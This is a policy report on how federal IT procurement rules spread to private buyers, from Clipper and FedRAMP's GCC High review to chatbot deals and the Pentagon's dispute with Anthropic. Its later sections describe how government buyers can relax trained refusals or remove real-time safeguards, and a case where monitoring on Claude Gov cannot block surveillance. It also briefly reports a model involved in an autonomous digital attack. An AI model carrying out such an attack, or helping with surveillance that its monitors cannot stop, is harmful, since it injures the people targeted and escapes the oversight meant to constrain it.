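Between 2004 and 2006 the Air Force worked with Microsoft on a single set of secure settings for its Windows computers. It put them on more than 500,000 machines, according to Route Fifty's *DOD's standards bearer* (2008). In March 2007 the White House budget office told all federal agencies to adopt common secure settings for Windows by 1 February 2008. These settings became known as the Federal Desktop Core Configuration.

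The configuration greatly reduced the number of staff with administrator rights, which let a user install programs and change the system. InformationWeek's *White House Sets Single Security Configuration For Windows Computers* reports that the rules also applied to software suppliers. Under any contract signed after 30 June 2007, suppliers' programs had to work on computers with these settings, and programs for ordinary users had to run without administrator rights.

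Computer sales probably didn't spread the settings themselves very far. When Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Emtec began delivering PCs to the Air Force with the settings already in place, Route Fifty's *FDCC model branches out* (2008) reported that this made the machines different from others. A manufacturer can load separate settings for the Air Force at almost no cost, so it has little reason to give them to every customer.

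The one claim of wider influence comes from Ken Page, who managed the federal configuration programme at Microsoft. In Route Fifty's *Air Force sets standards for servers* (2008), he said that standard settings for servers were "becoming the industry norm" and that Microsoft had helped develop them for Miami-Dade County and for large corporations. Page had an interest in promoting the idea, and he didn't say that these customers were copying the Air Force. In the same interview he called the concept "still new across the IT community".

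The duty on software suppliers was more likely to affect private buyers. A supplier that rewrote its accounting program to run without administrator rights would have little reason to keep selling companies the old version. But Microsoft was already pushing suppliers in this direction. Windows Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007, ran most programs without administrator rights by default, even when an administrator was logged in. Any supplier that wanted its program to work smoothly on Vista had to make much the same changes.

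It is also unclear who influenced whom. Slides by Heitkamp (2007), the Air Force official who led the project, list Microsoft among the developers of the settings, alongside the NSA, NIST and the military services. According to Route Fifty's *The long road toward standard configuration* (2007), these organisations spent four days in November 2006 agreeing on the settings for Vista. Microsoft could have recommended similar settings to its business customers without any federal rule, so there is only weak evidence that the rule changed what private companies did.

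The configuration addressed a real danger. Attackers often get in through careless settings or outdated software, and malicious programs can do less damage when the user has no administrator rights. But the settings could not stop an attacker who exploited an unknown flaw or tricked an employee into giving away a password. Because all the Air Force's computers had the same settings, Microsoft could test its security updates on that configuration before releasing them, which saved the Air Force time. Calls to the Air Force's help desks also fell by 40%, and the Air Force saved $100 million by merging more than 30 Microsoft contracts into one. Large companies could expect similar savings, so they had good reasons to standardise their computers whatever the government did.

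### Microsoft's audit logs

In 2021, the White House budget office ordered federal agencies to keep detailed records of activity on their computer systems. They had to keep most types of record for 12 months in a form that staff could search quickly, then for another 18 months in storage. Because the order applied to agencies, Microsoft didn't have to include the records in its basic service, and it continued to charge extra for some of the most useful ones, including a log of which emails someone had opened.

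In the summer of 2023, the State Department noticed strange activity in one of these premium logs through an alert its security staff had written for unusual access to mailboxes. It reported this to Microsoft, which traced the activity to a hacking group linked to China that it calls Storm-0558. The group had broken into the email of about 25 organisations. Customers without the premium logs would have found it much harder to see that anyone had read their messages.

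Microsoft changed its policy soon afterwards:

1. When the attack became public in July 2023, officials from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told reporters that they would work with Microsoft and other companies to provide security features without extra fees.
2. About a week later, on 19 July, Microsoft agreed to add the logs to its standard service and keep them for 180 days by default instead of 90.
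3. Microsoft tested the wider logging with a group of federal agencies for six months. In February 2024, CISA announced that all civilian agencies would get it, whichever licence they had, and that Microsoft would turn it on automatically.
4. Microsoft also extended the logs to private companies. CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* explains that the Defense Department and federal agencies received them first. The playbook is written for government agencies and businesses with Microsoft's E3 or G3 licences and above, so companies on cheaper plans may not have had the same access.

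Cybersecurity Dive reported that Microsoft acted after "days of withering criticism". CISA and Senator Ron Wyden had both pressed for the change. Wyden accused Microsoft of selling insecure products and then charging customers for security add-ons, and he wanted the government to make security features standard in its contracts. CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft and stood to gain from criticizing it, also attacked Microsoft's record.

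This is the clearest of the six cases in which the government's needs changed a product for private customers. Microsoft had been charging for the logs. It agreed to stop about a week after the hack became public and announced the change with CISA. It may have acted partly to calm other customers, since the attack had damaged its reputation. But the 2021 order alone had not changed the product. For nearly two years, agencies had to keep good logs while Microsoft charged for some of them, and the charge ended only after a serious attack on a prominent customer and the public pressure that followed.

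Private customers still received less than the government required of itself. By default, a company loses its logs after 180 days, while the 2021 order calls for 30 months in all. Better logs can help a customer discover an attack if someone examines them, but they don't keep intruders out. Storm-0558 got in by forging the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in, using a stolen Microsoft signing key that only Microsoft could have protected.

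### The Clipper chip

Smid and Branstad wrote in 1988 that the NSA was planning to replace DES with secret algorithms of its own design. Manufacturers would put them in chips with a protective coating to prevent reverse engineering. The NSA hoped that selling to both government and commercial customers would make the products cheaper. The problems Smid and Branstad listed were that nobody could use a secret algorithm in ordinary software, foreign manufacturers would probably not be allowed to build it, and limited competition could raise prices.

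The Clinton administration ran into similar problems when it announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. The chip was meant to encrypt telephone calls using a secret algorithm designed by the NSA. Its keys were 80 bits long, which allowed about 17 million times as many possible keys as DES. But the government would hold a copy of each chip's own key, split between two agencies. Police with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both halves and decrypt it.

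The administration kept the Clipper chip voluntary for private companies and tried to establish it partly through government purchases. AT&T had developed a device for encrypting phone calls with DES, and officials persuaded it to offer a Clipper version instead. The Justice Department ordered several thousand. Officials hoped that government orders would lower the price and that companies would then buy Clipper to make secure calls to agencies and each other. The administration also made Clipper products easier to export than other strong encryption.

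Almost nobody outside government wanted encryption devices whose keys the American government held. Civil liberties groups and software companies objected that officials could misuse the keys or lose them to thieves. Foreign customers had no reason to buy such a device. People could already encrypt their messages with free software, such as Pretty Good Privacy, that gave the government no access. By 1996 the administration had moved on to other proposals for access to encrypted messages.

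Clipper would have protected callers against ordinary eavesdroppers, but officials were more worried about losing the ability to tap criminals' phones. It had an obvious weakness for that purpose, because criminals could use other encryption. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that they could also evade wiretaps while using Clipper itself. Each call carried a block of data that police needed to recover the key, and the chip at the other end checked this block with a code that had only 65,536 possible values. A caller could try fake blocks until one passed the check, and the call would then be encrypted without the police being able to decrypt it.

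Clipper is strong evidence that a large buyer can't always create a private market. The secrecy, the government's access to keys and the free alternatives all put customers off, so we can't tell exactly why Clipper failed. But all three mattered much more to private buyers than price, the main thing government orders could change.

### NIST's password advice

In 2004 NIST published guidance for federal agencies on checking the identity of people who used their services online. An appendix estimated how hard different passwords were to guess. If a website required both capital letters and digits or symbols, NIST added six bits to its estimate, treating the password as 64 times harder to guess.

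Many companies adopted rules of this kind. Employees and customers had to choose passwords with a capital letter, a digit and a symbol, and often had to replace them every 60 or 90 days. The federal desktop configuration also encouraged regular replacement by making passwords expire after 60 days. Auditors could easily check the rules, and administrators could turn them on in Windows with a few clicks.

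NIST did not invent these rules, though. The Defense Department had recommended regular password changes in 1985, and Microsoft gave Windows NT an option to require complex passwords in the 1990s. The payment card industry published its own security standard in 2004, which required shops and banks to change passwords every 90 days. Companies that took card payments had to follow that standard regardless of NIST's guidance. Moderate evidence suggests that the guidance helped the rules spread, mainly because so many security policies cited it, but there is little reason to think that companies would have gone without the rules if NIST had not recommended them.

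The rules were based on weak evidence. William Burr, who wrote much of the 2004 guidance, told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2017 that he had wanted to study real passwords but NIST's computer administrators had refused to let him. He had relied heavily on a paper from the 1980s instead. Researchers could later study large collections of real passwords that hackers had stolen and published. Many people had met the rules in predictable ways, such as by capitalising the first letter and adding "1!" to the end.

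Forced password changes worked badly for the same reason. In 2010 Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter, of the University of North Carolina, examined old passwords from more than 7,700 university accounts. They found that for about 17% of accounts, someone who knew the previous password could guess the new one within five attempts.

In June 2017 NIST reversed its advice, telling agencies to stop requiring particular mixtures of characters and to stop making passwords expire unless there were signs that someone had stolen them. It told them instead to allow long passwords and reject any that appeared on lists of common or stolen ones. Burr said he regretted much of the earlier advice he had written.

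Private companies were slow to follow the government in dropping password expiry. Microsoft removed it from its recommended Windows settings in 2019, but the 2022 version of the card industry's standard still required a change every 90 days in some cases where a password was the only protection. Once a rule is in contracts, audit checklists and software settings, its original author can't simply withdraw it.

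### Which rules spread

The table compares the evidence for each case. It separates the Orange Book's lower and upper classes because they had such different results.

| Government rule | What private buyers adopted | Evidence that the government caused this | Danger that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | A common encryption method for banking | Fairly strong for the timing, weak for the size of the benefit | Attackers able to try every key |
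| Orange Book, C2 | Login, access and audit controls in standard operating systems | Moderate | Software flaws and attacks over networks |
| Orange Book, B2 to A1 | Almost nothing | Strong evidence that government demand was too small | The upper classes reached too few systems to make much difference |
| Federal desktop configuration | Possibly more software that ran without administrator rights | Weak | Unknown flaws and deceived users |
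| Microsoft's audit logs | More detailed logs at no extra charge, kept for longer | Strong for the pressure after the 2023 attack, weak for the 2021 order | Intruders with a stolen key |
| Clipper | Almost nothing | Strong evidence that government orders failed to create a market | Criminals who used other encryption or bypassed the police access |
| Password advice | Complex passwords and forced changes | Moderate for the spread, weak for the origin | Predictable passwords |

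The rules that spread were mostly cheap for vendors to meet, and administrators could see that they were in place. An administrator can open an audit log, switch on password expiry, or check whether a product uses DES. Many customers also wanted these things before the government required them. A mathematical proof of a system's design has none of these advantages. Faigin says "people don't pay for invisible assurance," and a proof is expensive and makes no difference that a customer can see in daily use.

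Password rules were easy for the people who set them, but employees had to invent and remember the passwords and had little say in the rules. A rule can therefore spread even if it is a nuisance for most of the people who have to follow it.

Lipner concluded that the government was too small a market to fundamentally change how vendors built their products. On the audit logs, the government made more progress through public criticism than through its own record-keeping rules.

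A rule's popularity was a poor guide to whether it was right. Companies kept buying DES products for years after experts warned about the short key, and they adopted password rules with little evidence behind them. The Orange Book's upper classes failed commercially even though they required much more thorough checks than C2. In each case, customers responded to price, convenience and official approval, none of which showed how well the rule would work against a determined attacker.

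These well-known cases may exaggerate the government's influence, because historians and journalists have less reason to write about federal rules that no private company noticed. Even so, they suggest which chatbot rules are most likely to spread. Single sign-on and exportable logs are much like the C2 features. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon is closer to A1, since it requires scarce experts and produces nothing an ordinary customer can see. The comparison with A1 has an important limit, because hardly any vendor would have sought that rating without the prospect of government sales, whereas leading AI developers already test for dangerous capabilities under their own frontier safety frameworks.

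## When a product is in wide use before its review is finished

With DES and the Orange Book, officials wrote the rules first and vendors decided whether to follow them. With cloud software, agencies can start using a product before reviewers examine it, and by the time they do, a refusal would disrupt whole departments. If the same thing happens with chatbots, vendors will set the government's baseline through their products, and private companies that copy the government will adopt that baseline too.

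### The review of GCC High

The best-documented case is GCC High, a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reconstructed its FedRAMP review from internal memos, emails, logs and meeting minutes, and from interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

FedRAMP couldn't keep up with demand at the time, so many agencies used its standards to review products themselves. The Justice Department did this with GCC High. Only US citizens could help run the department's IT systems without a waiver, and its specialists thought GCC High could meet that rule. A private assessment firm evaluated the product, and then the department did so itself. In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, the deputy chief information officer, approved GCC High and soon deployed it across the department. Her approval also put it on FedRAMP's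 public marketplace as "in process".

FedRAMP's reviewers received the application that April. They asked for data-flow diagrams, which show each step data takes between servers and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. Without these, a reviewer can't tell whether an email is unencrypted for part of its route. Microsoft said diagrams for every service would be too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with its email service, Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that didn't show where encryption happened. The reviewers then supplied a template, but they never got the detail they wanted. Members of the team told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided that detail.

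John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact for the review, called the requests a "rock fetching exercise" and complained that no standard existed for such drawings. Two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers gave another explanation: Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map its products, some of which relied on decades-old code.

The outside assessors could have settled the question, but the company under review hires and pays them. FedRAMP knew that this might discourage criticism, so it encouraged assessors to share their concerns in confidence. A former reviewer said that Coalfire and Kratos, the two firms Microsoft hired, both did so in 2020 and admitted they could hardly get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and it stands by its recommendation of GCC High. FedRAMP thought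 Kratos should have pushed Microsoft harder, so it put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which could have led to Kratos losing its accreditation.

GSA, which houses FedRAMP, told ProPublica that the payment system creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards. It added that assessors should report problems as formal findings. An agency that reads only the official report won't learn about concerns the assessor raised in private.

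The 2023 attack that led Microsoft to stop charging for its audit logs also hit GCC, Microsoft's cheaper government cloud, which FedRAMP had already authorized. That October, Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, ended the review of GCC High and told Microsoft it would have to start again. His staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions.

By then many organisations were using GCC High. Other agencies had taken the Justice Department's approval as a sign that the product met federal standards. The Pentagon required its contractors' cloud products to meet FedRAMP's standards, and Microsoft sold GCC High to companies such as Boeing on the basis that it met them. At a meeting in December 2023, Rogers sat beside Bergin and criticised FedRAMP's work.

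Pete Waterman, who became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024, restarted the review with a new team. The team set the diagrams aside and looked at other evidence, but got through only two of the many services in GCC High, Exchange Online and Teams. It found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly the company fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

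FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024. In a written summary, the team explained that a refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". It considered authorization with continued oversight the "better value". In an attached cover report, FedRAMP warned of unknown risks and told agencies to examine the evidence carefully.

### Microsoft's and GSA's replies

Microsoft disputes this account. In *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026), the executive in charge of Office 365 engineering, calls the reporting "flawed" and the review "comprehensive and exhaustive". Lorimer argues that long exchanges with reviewers are normal for such a large service, and that FedRAMP authorizations usually come with a plan for fixing remaining problems. The reply doesn't mention the diagrams or the reason the team gave for its decision. Microsoft told ProPublica that FedRAMP had never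 sent it the team's harsh findings. Bergin called them "pretty damning" when a reporter read them to him.

GSA didn't answer written questions about GCC High, but said that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote the 2024 White House memo on FedRAMP, thinks the public expects more. The memo called for an expert programme that could check vendors' security claims.

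An outsider can't easily judge the quarrel over the diagrams, and some of ProPublica's sources are anonymous. There is stronger evidence of why FedRAMP approved the product, because the team wrote down its reason. The approval may still have been reasonable, since agencies would probably have kept using GCC High without it, and the conditions at least gave FedRAMP some continuing oversight. ProPublica doesn't report that anyone broke into GCC High through a gap the reviewers had missed. The Justice Department's decision to deploy the product in 2020, before the central review had begun, did the most to limit FedRAMP's choices.

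### How early use leads to approval

The GCC High case suggests a sequence that could occur with other products:

1. One agency approves a product for its own use and deploys it before the central review is finished.
2. Other agencies and contractors follow, partly because the first one did. They move their email and files into the product and train their staff to use it.
3. Refusal becomes more expensive. In early 2020 it would mainly have affected the Justice Department, but by 2024 it would have disrupted several agencies and threatened the contracts of defence companies.
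4. The reviewers approve the product with conditions, though they still lack answers to their main questions.
5. Buyers who don't know about those questions take the approval as proof that the product is secure.

Wide use favours approval even though it also makes a break-in more damaging. A refusal immediately disrupts agencies that can complain, while an unknown flaw may never cause harm. One reviewer told the Justice Department, "We can't even quantify the unknowns". A vendor that is slow to provide information therefore benefits, whether or not it means to, because its product has more time to spread and the reviewers have less evidence to justify a refusal.

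FedRAMP accepted less evidence from Microsoft than its reviewers said they had asked of every other provider. The product's popularity determined the standard FedRAMP applied to it, but FedRAMP didn't lower its written standard for everyone.

A security review can leave out a lot, as the Justice Department later learned. In 2025 it discovered from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft was using engineers in China to service its cloud systems, despite the department's citizenship rule. The security plan Microsoft had submitted didn't mention foreign engineers, though the company says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. Microsoft has since ended the practice for government systems.

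Agencies also used unreviewed products other than GCC High. *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that nine agencies were using cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorized, although the White House budget office requires agencies to use the programme. Agencies told GAO that they lacked the money and staff to sponsor reviews, and vendors complained of inconsistent assessors. These complaints came from six agencies and 13 vendors that GAO had selected, so they don't show how common the problems were.

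### ChatGPT for a dollar

Agencies can adopt chatbots quickly because prices have been so low. GSA's OneGov programme negotiates standard prices and terms with technology vendors for the whole federal government. By April 2026 it had more than 20 contracts, and at least 16 large agencies had used them, according to Federal News Network's *Gruenbaum leaving as GSA FAS commissioner* (2026). Under one of these contracts, each agency could get ChatGPT for $1 until 30 September 2026.

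OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) sets out the terms that replaced the $1 deal. From October 2026 to the end of 2028, OpenAI waives its licence fee of $15 per user per month and charges half price for usage. An agency with 10,000 users would save $1.8 million a year on licences alone. OpenAI is making the same offer to state, local and tribal governments. More than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT under earlier agreements, and about 23 million are now eligible.

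The other large vendors' offers have also changed. Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, reported that the deals for Gemini and Claude would expire on the same day as the $1 offer and that GSA had not yet announced renewals. GSA agreed to a 40% discount on Claude in late October. GSA credits OneGov with nearly $1.7 billion in savings, including $1.4 billion from AI tools. If GSA measured those savings against list prices, they probably include money that agencies would never have spent.

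In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026), who reports on cybersecurity for ProPublica, compares these offers with an earlier one from Microsoft. After a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, Microsoft promised the government $150 million in technical services and a "free" security upgrade. Dudley's lesson is that "there's no such thing as a free lunch". A discount can attract customers who later find it hard to leave, and OpenAI's discount ends after 27 months.

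The new terms also make leaving easier in some ways. Agencies have no minimum commitment, and because they pay for what they use, they can see what the chatbot costs and cut back. Under the $1 deal, managers had little financial reason to ask whether anyone needed it.

A low price doesn't mean that an agency has skipped its security review, but the health department did adopt ChatGPT in 2025 before FedRAMP had approved it. It may have relied on its own review, as the Justice Department did with GCC High. The health department banned entering sensitive data, so it risked much less than the Justice Department, which put court and law enforcement records at risk.

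### The Pentagon's 30-day target

In a Department of War (2026) strategy memo of 9 January, Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors for staff to get the latest models within 30 days of public release. He made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts the target with the 18 months Microsoft took to offer GPT-4 in its top-secret government cloud. The comparison exaggerates the change somewhat, because that cloud is cut off from other networks and GenAI.mil is mostly for unclassified work.

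Hegseth also listed security authorizations, testing and certification among the "blockers" the department must eliminate when they slow its use of AI. He created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of a model that doesn't quite behave as people intend. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. More funding would therefore be easier to secure for a product that spreads quickly, which could make the product harder to remove if reviewers later found a problem.

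The department has found the target difficult to meet. ChatGPT Mil opened on 31 August 2026 with GPT-5.4 Terra. Almost four weeks earlier, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) had reported that government users could get the newer GPT-5.6 models through the FedRAMP-authorized version of ChatGPT Enterprise. The Pentagon was probably late by its own standard, though opening a new vendor's service is harder than updating a model on an existing one.

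Kelley also noted that one of the GPT-5.6 models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack weeks earlier. The attack didn't keep the models out of the authorized service because FedRAMP doesn't usually assess individual models.

### FedRAMP's staff and the speed of 20x

FedRAMP (2025) admits it was "operating in crisis" in late 2024. Reviews took more than a year, sometimes almost two, and only a little over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. Over the next fiscal year, FedRAMP issued a record 144 authorizations and cleared its backlog.

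It did this while losing staff. The Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency cut the programme early on, and by ProPublica's account it has roughly two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Suppose FedRAMP had spent as long on each of those 144 services as it had on GCC High by October 2023:

144 services × 480 hours = 69,120 hours

At 2,000 working hours a year, that is the work of about 35 full-time staff. GCC High was unusually difficult, and most services need far less time. But the programme plans to certify thousands of products, and at its size it can't investigate many of them so thoroughly.

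FedRAMP's answer is 20x, which requires a vendor's evidence to cover a set of "Key Security Indicators", or measures of how well its security works. The first pilot drew 26 submissions for low-risk services, and FedRAMP initially authorized 12. FedRAMP opened a second pilot, at the moderate level, to vendors that had passed the first, AI services on its priority list and some security tools (FedRAMP, 2026). It received 14 qualifying submissions. The process left the pilot stage on 25 June 2026, when FedRAMP promised "clearer, more measurable, and more reusable evidence" in *Propelling Change* (2026). By early November, nearly 100 products had started certification, including some from Anthropic, as Will reported.

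People who have worked for FedRAMP told ProPublica that the programme had become little more than a rubber stamp for industry. They spoke before the final 20x rules came out, so they can't have been judging how those rules work. FedRAMP points out that the first full 20x certification came more than 17 months after 20x was announced, and was only at the entry level.

A faster process could prevent a repeat of what happened with GCC High. Agencies had nearly five years to become dependent on that product. If a review takes a few weeks, far fewer people will be using the product when reviewers decide. Fixed indicators would also make it harder for vendors to argue, as Bergin did, that nobody had told them what to provide. Lorimer welcomed the reform too, though a vendor's support is little evidence of how strict a review is.

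A quick review may miss problems that a slower one would find. An indicator can show that a vendor fixes known vulnerabilities on time, but it may not reveal a badly designed system unless someone thought to measure that part of the design. The number of products that FedRAMP turns down or sends back would be a better test of 20x than the number it approves.

FedRAMP has made partial approvals easier to see. According to FedRAMP, its marketplace began flagging products with a corrective action plan in July 2026 and added an "In Remediation" status. In October it began to show which certifications date from the 20x pilot. The warnings about GCC High, by contrast, were in a cover report that ProPublica heard about from people familiar with it.

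These labels may matter soon. Agencies were already widely using pilot-certified products, including ChatGPT, before FedRAMP had finished the full rules. FedRAMP hasn't yet had to make a choice about ChatGPT much like the one it faced in December 2024, but it would if OpenAI's service fell short of a full requirement.

### What vendors disclose when local governments ask

Agencies would depend less on official approvals if vendors told them enough to judge a product themselves. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines a form designed for this purpose, the GovAI Coalition's "FactSheet", which asks AI vendors 23 open-ended questions about how their systems work. The coalition consists mostly of state and local governments, and more than 300 public bodies have used the form.

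Two of the researchers scored 39 completed FactSheets on a three-point scale, using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got full marks for this. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one gave no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned a measure such as accuracy. None of the vendors that reported results had tested their product on a public dataset, so buyers couldn't compare their products.

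The interviews suggest several reasons. Some vendors treated the form as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Others feared that competitors would get their answers through public records requests. Many had built their products on another company's model and didn't know how that company had trained it. Agencies often fell back on security certificates such as SOC 2, because no comparable certificate existed for how a model behaves.

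This is some of the most direct evidence that public buyers use a security check to make up for what they don't know about AI. It comes from voluntary forms and mostly from small vendors, and no vendor interviewed had more than 200 employees. OpenAI and Google publish much more about their models. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that governments use the forms to start a conversation with vendors, and judge quality through independent audits, trials and their own tests.

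### Changing models, and the case of Copilot

Federal agencies can replace a chatbot more easily than they could replace GCC High, because staff can switch from ChatGPT to Gemini without moving years of email. USAi and GenAI.mil both offer models from several vendors, so an official who distrusts one can remove it and leave staff with the others. Hegseth's memo also requires programmes that buy AI to use modular designs, in which another company can replace a part without the main contractor's help. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic kept Claude off GenAI.mil, but the platform still reached well over a million people.

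A shared platform that lets agencies switch models makes it less likely that a single chatbot will become too widely used to refuse, but it doesn't remove the problem. Most users of GSA's own chatbot never changed the default model. Staff who build assistants around one model may have to test them again on another. Agencies could also come to depend on the platform itself, even if they can replace every model on it. Switching helps only when one vendor is safer than the rest. If all of them lack the same safeguard, a government that needs a chatbot has to accept the gap or build its own.

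Changing vendors is harder when the AI is part of software that an agency already uses. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, found signs of this in the statements that most Australian government bodies must publish about their use of AI. In November 2025 they searched the websites of 173 bodies, excluding defence and intelligence agencies, and found statements from 101. They sorted all 2,923 sentences in those statements by subject.

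Every statement covered compliance with rules, and 92% described some form of monitoring, but only 41% defined AI. Agencies that dealt with vulnerable people often promised that a human would make the final decision, but they generally didn't explain how that person would check the AI's work or how often anyone overruled it.

Office productivity was the most common use. Many agencies, including the Digital Transformation Agency, which sets the government's AI policy, named Microsoft 365 Copilot, though Pan and colleagues don't say how many. They think agencies adopted Copilot through their existing Microsoft licences and relied on the company's safeguards for data security and for the model itself. Those safeguards don't determine which tasks staff should give it. An employee can ask Copilot to summarise a sensitive briefing or draft a policy as easily as they can ask for help with a routine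 email.

The statements average only 554 words, and agencies wrote them about themselves, so readers can't tell from them how carefully anyone reviewed Copilot before turning it on. But they do illustrate how a vendor's choices can become a government's normal practice without a separate decision to buy a chatbot. An agency that disliked Copilot's safeguards could switch it off, but it would still need Microsoft for its email and documents, so it would have less leverage to negotiate better safeguards.

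## When the government asks vendors for fewer restrictions

The Pentagon has far more leverage over its vendors than does an agency that gets Copilot along with its email. Starting in the autumn of 2025, it pressed Anthropic for fewer restrictions on Claude. If vendors give in to such demands and then offer everyone the same terms, a government baseline could weaken safeguards for private users.

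### Usage policies, refusals and customers' rules

People use "guardrails" to mean several kinds of limit on a chatbot, and a government buyer has to change each kind in a different way.

| Limit | How it works | What a government buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The customer promises the vendor not to use the model for certain purposes | Negotiate new contract terms |
| Trained refusals | The model declines some requests because of how the vendor trained it | Ask for a different model, or for standing instructions that relax some refusals |
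| Real-time safeguards | Separate software flags or blocks harmful requests and answers | Ask the vendor to weaken or remove the software |
| The customer's own rules | An employer tells its staff what they may do with the chatbot | Change the rules without asking the vendor |

Usage policies are common among AI vendors, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The clearest account of how one works in a military deployment is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which ruled on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

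The Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers, under a looser policy than commercial users had. As of January 2026, the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would carry out deadly attacks without human control. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the models. Its commercial service has software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, but the equivalent on Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.

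Suppose an analyst asks Claude Gov to build profiles of a million Americans from phone-location data. The usage policy forbids this but can't block the request. Neither can the monitoring software, though it may record a high score. Claude might refuse if its training covers such a case. If Claude doesn't refuse, only the analyst's judgement, the department's rules and the law are left to prevent the surveillance.

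Trained refusals can interfere with legitimate government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. But a vendor can rewrite a contract much faster than it can retrain a model. According to Lin, Anthropic can't update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new one to replace it.

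### The two limits that Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare were in force throughout, and Lin found that the Pentagon had not treated them as a security risk.

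That autumn the two sides began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

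Michael saw a practical danger in the limits. He told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If they did propose this, a commander might have had to wait for Anthropic's permission during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in military decisions.

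Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials on 9 January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services, in the same memo that set the 30-day target for new models. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February.

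### The measures against Anthropic

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for unrelated work. GSA suspended Claude on USAi that day, and other agencies cut off access over the following week. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

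Officials kept negotiating anyway. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the court record includes news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. It seems more likely that the government wanted Anthropic's models and was using the designation to get them on its own terms.

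Soon after the designation, more than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competing model for its work on a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic estimated that if the full measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients.

### Two lawsuits and where they stand

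The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., the company stresses that the two laws are separate legal authorities (Anthropic, 2026). The laws are worded differently, which helps explain how one court could rule for Anthropic and the other for the Pentagon.

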